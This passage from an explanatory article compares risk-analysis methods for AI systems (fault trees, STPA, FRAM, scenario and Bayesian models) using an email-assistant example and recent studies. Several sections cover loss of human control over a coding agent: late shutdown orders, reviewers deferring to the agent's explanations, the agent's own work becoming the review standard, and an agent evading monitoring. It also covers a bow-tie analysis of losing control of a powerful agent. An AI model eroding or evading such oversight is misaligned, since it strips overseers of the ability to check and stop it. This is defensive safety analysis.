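Simulation makes this easier to check, because the analyst knows the true causes. In *Inferring failure processes via causality analysis* (January 2026), De Fazio, Depaire and colleagues used more than a million log entries from a simulated system of ten components to infer which events caused which. Of the causes their software reported, 97 percent were real, and it found 97 percent of the real ones. It also got the logical rule exactly right in 90 percent of cases. When they added false events to the log, the scores fell to between 70 and 80 percent on average, mainly because the software missed real causes. They recommend that experts supply the outline of the tree and let the software refine it.

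*Data-Driven Synthesis of Stochastic Fault Trees for Proactive Maintenance of Railway Vehicles* (Carnevali, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way for the control units of passenger trains. It takes the timing of failures from diagnostic logs and repair records, but the structure of the tree from schematics and experts.

An algorithm cannot add a leaf to the tree for an event that nobody recorded, but simulated runs can reveal that a leaf is missing. For example, the email assistant's tree omits the route through calendar invitations, which raises the probability of a leak from 0.008 to about 0.058. If the company simulates 10,000 periods of use, it will see about 576 leaks, and in about 496 of them neither of the tree's two minimal cut sets will have occurred. The analyst can open any of those 496 runs and see what the assistant did. This works only if the simulated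 office has a calendar. Without one, the company would see about 80 leaks, as the incomplete tree predicts.

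## Which methods do AI risk analysts now combine with trees?

Simulation reveals a missing leaf only if the simulator contains its cause. Analysts can also look for missing leaves on paper, before a system runs. Several recent studies of AI do this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its best-known advocate, the engineer Nancy Leveson, argues that most accidents in software-heavy systems happen because parts that work as designed interact badly, or because a human or automated controller gives the wrong command, rather than because a part breaks.

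### Unsafe commands instead of broken parts

Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, describe four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, and the hazards, meaning states of the system that can lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to which parts of the system, and what feedback comes back.
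3. For each command, or "control action", find the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

The third step uses a fixed checklist of four ways a command can be unsafe. Suppose the company with the email assistant adds a program that can hold an outgoing message until an employee approves it. The loss is that an outsider gets confidential data, and the hazard is that a message containing such data is about to be sent. The command is "hold this message".

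| Way to be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The program does not recognize the data as confidential |
| Given when it should not be | The program holds so many harmless messages that employees approve everything unread |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The hold arrives after the message has left |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The program releases the message after ten minutes without an answer |

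For the late hold, the fourth step might show that the program and the mail server both work as their makers intended, but the program checks messages once a minute and the server sends them immediately. The company then needs a rule that the server must wait for the check.

Advocates of STPA criticize fault trees for tracing every accident to failed components. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues set fault trees and event trees aside partly for this reason in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). They also object that such methods need a clearly identifiable triggering event, but people may lose control of an AI system gradually.

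The first objection concerns how engineers usually draw trees, not what a tree can contain. "The hold arrives too late" can be a leaf, just as glare and a weak detector can. But an engineer who asks only which parts can fail is unlikely to think of it, while the STPA checklist covers it directly. The second objection is harder to answer. An analyst can choose a point at which control counts as lost, but the choice will be as arbitrary as the time limits for detection and planning in the car example.

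### STPA applied to AI

Carlucci and colleagues analyzed a generic AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own code. They define loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop those changes in time to prevent serious harm. They did not estimate probabilities because there is no catalog of steps like MITRE ATT&CK for this risk, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of how models tend to behave are too immature.

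One unsafe command in their analysis is a shutdown order given after the agent has already produced harmful output. The safety team may have received the warning late, or its approval procedure may have taken too long. They also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variation in work can add up to harm. For example, the agent submits its code with an explanation, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to confirm it instead of judging the code independently. Over months, the agent's code and tests also become the standard by which reviewers judge its later work.

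The FRAM analysis also identified a slow decline in safeguards that an ordinary tree would not show. Pressure to work faster weakens several safeguards at once, as exceptions accumulate and reviewers get more code to check. Suppose three independent safeguards each miss a bad change with probability 0.1, so that all three miss it with probability 0.001. If each probability rises to 0.2, the combined probability rises eightfold, to 0.008, although no new event has occurred. An analyst can update the tree with the new probabilities, but only after noticing the decline.

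Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and do not claim that these problems occur at any company. FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls, so it does not cover an agent that tries to evade monitoring.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, used STPA on a system much like the email assistant. Their agent resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send email. In their example, which involves no attacker, a user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues.

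The analysis required that emails leave out private details and that the agent promptly tell everyone affected about a change. Doshi and colleagues turned these requirements into exact rules for software outside the agent to enforce. Private data may not flow to a recipient who is not entitled to it, and one email to each attendee must directly follow every change. They described the system in Alloy, a program that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked data, but it found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The check covered a model of the agent rather than a running agent, and its result depends on correct labels for what is private.

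STPA also has difficulty with learned components. Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) point out in *UniSTPA* that analysts usually draw a self-driving model as a single controller, which hides problems inside it, as a single leaf does in a fault tree. They therefore drew separate controllers for functions such as perception and planning, and extended the analysis to the stages before release. They found unsafe actions by developers, such as designing training scenes that leave out part of the road environment. An analyst who examined only the finished car would see the effect of such an omission without finding its source.

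Language models can also do part of the analysis, but their work needs checking. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool in which a language model drafts the STPA, then applied STPA to tools of this kind. The controllers included the model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call. The hazards included an unlogged model call, instructions that changed between runs, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steered the analysis.

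From these hazards they derived 29 principles, 21 for what the tool writes and 8 for the system around it. On 20 adversarial test cases, giving the model the 21 principles raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest did not raise it. They also had the tool analyze its own design. Running on two strong models, it arrived at 18 of the 21 principles and all 8 of the others. Running on two weaker models, it arrived at 12 and 3. They identified matches by scanning for fixed word patterns, so these counts depend on wording as well as understanding.

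The tool makes the model consider all four types of unsafe command for every command in the control structure. But the model also draws the control structure, so the analysis leaves out any command missing from the drawing. A tree generated from a system model has the same limitation, since it is complete only relative to that system model.

### The same aircraft system, with and without a tree

The better evidence on whether STPA finds what a fault tree misses comes from outside AI. *An Integrated Model-Based Safety Analysis of Stall Warning and Protection Systems* (Nanda, Jahagirdar and Erabhovi, 2026) applies both methods to a system that warns pilots when an aircraft is about to stall and pushes the control column forward if they do not react.

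| | Fault tree | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 12 minimal cut sets | 31 unsafe control actions |
| Found by this method only | 3 | 9 |

One cut set combines a failed sensor for the wing's angle with a failed motor in the mechanism that pushes the column. The failure rates are 10⁻⁴ and 3.45 × 10⁻⁷, presumably per flight hour. If the failures are independent, the probability that both occur in the same hour is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, far below the limit of 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic failures. STPA also revealed a case that this calculation does not cover, in which the mechanism acts too late because the sensor's signal keeps dropping out and returning.

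The comparison favors STPA more than it should. Nanda and colleagues drew fault trees only for the two most severe failures, so some of STPA's nine extra findings may lie outside the trees' scope. Three of the 31 unsafe actions repeat the command and type of three others. One of their two main examples of what only STPA found, an unannounced error in the measured angle, also appears in their earlier list of hazards. The counts also measure different things, and nobody knows how many hazards the system has. Still, three events appeared only in the fault tree, which is a good reason to use both methods.

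### The price of the checklist

STPA produces no probabilities. The table for the email assistant does not show whether late holds matter more than employees who approve messages unread, or whether either is common enough to worry about. Carlucci and colleagues left their hazards unranked because they had no data on frequency. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) links unsafe actions to risk measures, but the values for those measures still have to come from other sources.

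STPA's output also grows fast. Raeisdanaei and colleagues calculate that a small system with 20 commands can have 80 unsafe control actions, which become 320 scenarios when each has four types of cause. In tests by Tetteh and colleagues, the language models produced between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system. Leveson and John Thomas's handbook presents STPA as quicker than older methods, but Kou and colleagues rate its cost as high and that of fault trees as low. Nanda and colleagues also found that STPA took the most modeling effort.

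Automation reduces the labor of an analysis but not the need to check it. According to Raeisdanaei and colleagues, two earlier studies found that at most about half of the STPA output from language models was correct. Two human analysts may also draw different control structures and so find different hazards, which Carlucci and colleagues regard as normal for such methods.

STPA-Sec extends STPA to cover attackers, but *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that three of the four tools it reviewed deal with device failures, not malicious attacks.

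### Risk assessment without failure rates for parts

Wisakanto and colleagues keep the probabilities. Because they doubt that a neural network has separable parts with failure rates of their own, their version of probabilistic risk assessment starts from the whole system's properties. Assessors go through four categories:

- **capabilities**, such as writing persuasive messages
- **domain knowledge**, such as how a company's accounts work
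- **affordances**, meaning what the system has the means to do, such as sending email
- **impact domains**, meaning the areas of life where harm could occur, such as customers' privacy

Analysts consider each category alone and in combination with others, and look for harm from both what the system does well and what it does badly. For example, an email assistant may insult a customer because it writes poorly, or deceive a customer because it writes very well.

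The framework keeps the causal pathways of the older method. Assessors trace a path forward from a property of the system to a harm, and backward from a harm to the properties that make it possible. For the email assistant, they ask what could go wrong because it can send mail, and what abilities it would need for customers' data to become public.

Assessors assign each pathway a likelihood band and a severity band, often an order of magnitude wide. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that precise probabilities would be misleading without data on past failures. The assessors record their evidence and assumptions, include results from other tests such as benchmarks and simulated attacks, and combine everything into a report card.

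Multiplying wide probability bands produces an even wider one. In the tree for the email assistant, the three steps of the attack have probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. An assessor who knew only that each lies between 0.1 and 1 could conclude only that the probability of the attack branch lies between 0.001 and 1, a range useless for choosing a defense. Assessors therefore need to judge a pathway as a whole or have better information about some of its steps. The four categories make assessors less likely to overlook an entire area of risk, but they do not guarantee that the list includes every pathway within an area.

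### Two proposals and an unsettled method

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which Jackson and colleagues wrote after a workshop of 22 experts, compares two newer proposals for quantifying AI risk. The comparison is not independent, because its authors include contributors to each proposal and the lead author of the adapted risk assessment.

In **scenario-based estimation**, analysts choose a few representative cases by attacker, target and method, estimate the yearly damage from each, and ask experts how much AI changes the figures. They then use repeated random draws to turn the estimates into a range. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applied this approach to nine cyberattack scenarios. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* lists fault trees and event trees as techniques for building the scenarios.

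**Bayesian networks** represent the wider system of attackers, AI abilities and defenses, without following each attack step by step. If the calculated risk crosses a preset limit, it could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

The workshop's participants reached no consensus on whether fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks or other diagrams best suit a given kind of AI risk. They largely agreed that the field will need several models, because a model that shows which defense works best may be poor at showing whether a limit has been crossed. Jackson and colleagues also suggest averaging several models, as weather forecasters do. Two models may give different estimates of total damage but rank defenses in the same order, and that may be enough for a decision.

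The email assistant example shows how useful such agreement is. One analyst uses the original tree, and another adds the forgotten route through calendar invitations, which has probability 0.05.

| | Original tree | Tree with calendar route |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.008 | 0.058 |
| Better filter | 0.005 | 0.055 |
| No accidental mistakes | 0.006 | 0.056 |
| Calendar route closed | not in the tree | 0.008 |

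Both analysts rank the better filter above preventing mistakes, although their totals differ by a factor of seven. Closing the calendar route is by far the best option, but only the second analyst can identify it. Their disagreement about the totals is more useful here than their agreement about the ranking, because it leads them to the missing route.

AI risk models in general have the same problem. Participants suggested that many current estimates are in effect lower bounds, because the chosen scenarios cover only part of the risk. A lower bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that it is acceptable.

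Since the predicted disasters have not happened, Jackson and colleagues propose checking parts of a risk model instead of its total estimate. For example, researchers can run a trial in which some novice hackers have an AI model and others do not, then compare the difference in results with the experts' estimate for the same step. They also recommend listing every assumption with its evidence, so that analysts know which numbers to revisit when a stronger AI model or a new kind of attack appears. Workshop participants did not agree on how often to update risk models, but they favored updating after such events over relying only on a fixed schedule.

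### What rules ask for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI directs developers of the most advanced models to model systemic risks and estimate their size. According to Jackson and colleagues, it calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, which it describes as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it also leaves the method largely open. A company could therefore submit a fault tree, an STPA or a set of written scenarios, and a regulator would have no agreed standard for judging whether it was adequate.

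Aviation rules limit the probability of failure per flight hour, from 10⁻³ for minor failures to 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones, so engineers need a method that produces numbers. Nanda and colleagues note that STPA results do not fit such limits directly.

Car makers work under ISO 26262, which covers hardware and software failures, and ISO 21448, which covers how the system behaves throughout its life (Zhong et al., 2026, *Research on Functional Safety Design for Passenger Vehicles Based on STPA*). ISO 21448 recommends both STPA and cause trees, which are structured like fault trees but may also include weak performance and the conditions that expose it. The methods volume of the German automobile association VDA (2025) likewise has separate sections on fault trees, analysis under ISO 21448, and STPA.

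### Dividing the work

Many analysts use a tree for what they already understand and another method to find what should go into it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* treats techniques such as STPA as a necessary addition to the usual hazard analysis. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025) cites earlier studies that combined STPA with fault trees for mobile robots and with Bayesian networks for a ship's fire-fighting system.

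In *AV-SLAF*, Lyu, Kou and colleagues (2025) combined STPA with cause trees to analyze self-driving vehicles in a port. They identified 84 pairs of a performance weakness and a condition that triggers it, and drew part of a cause tree for the software that plans and controls the vehicle's movements. Nanda and colleagues recommend four steps in a fixed order. Engineers rank failures by severity, calculate the probability of the worst ones with fault trees, use STPA to find unsafe commands, and link each unsafe command to the matching failure and cut set.

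A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree on the left, which shows what could cause a critical event, to an event tree on the right, which shows what could follow from it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the critical event is that people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. The barriers on the left include limits on computing power, and those on the right include an internationally coordinated shutdown. The diagram shows where a barrier belongs, but it has the same gaps as the two trees it combines.

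Adding STPA's findings to the tree changes the risk estimate for the email assistant. So far the leaf "the software lets the message out anyway" has had only one cause, a programming mistake with probability 0.01, which puts the attack branch at 0.00006. STPA added a second cause, the late hold. If one message in 20 leaves before the hold arrives, the leaf's probability rises to 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.0595 and the branch's to about 0.00036, six times as high. The company should therefore fix the timing before it looks for programming mistakes. It can measure how often messages leave too early by sending itself test messages at random times and counting how many get out.
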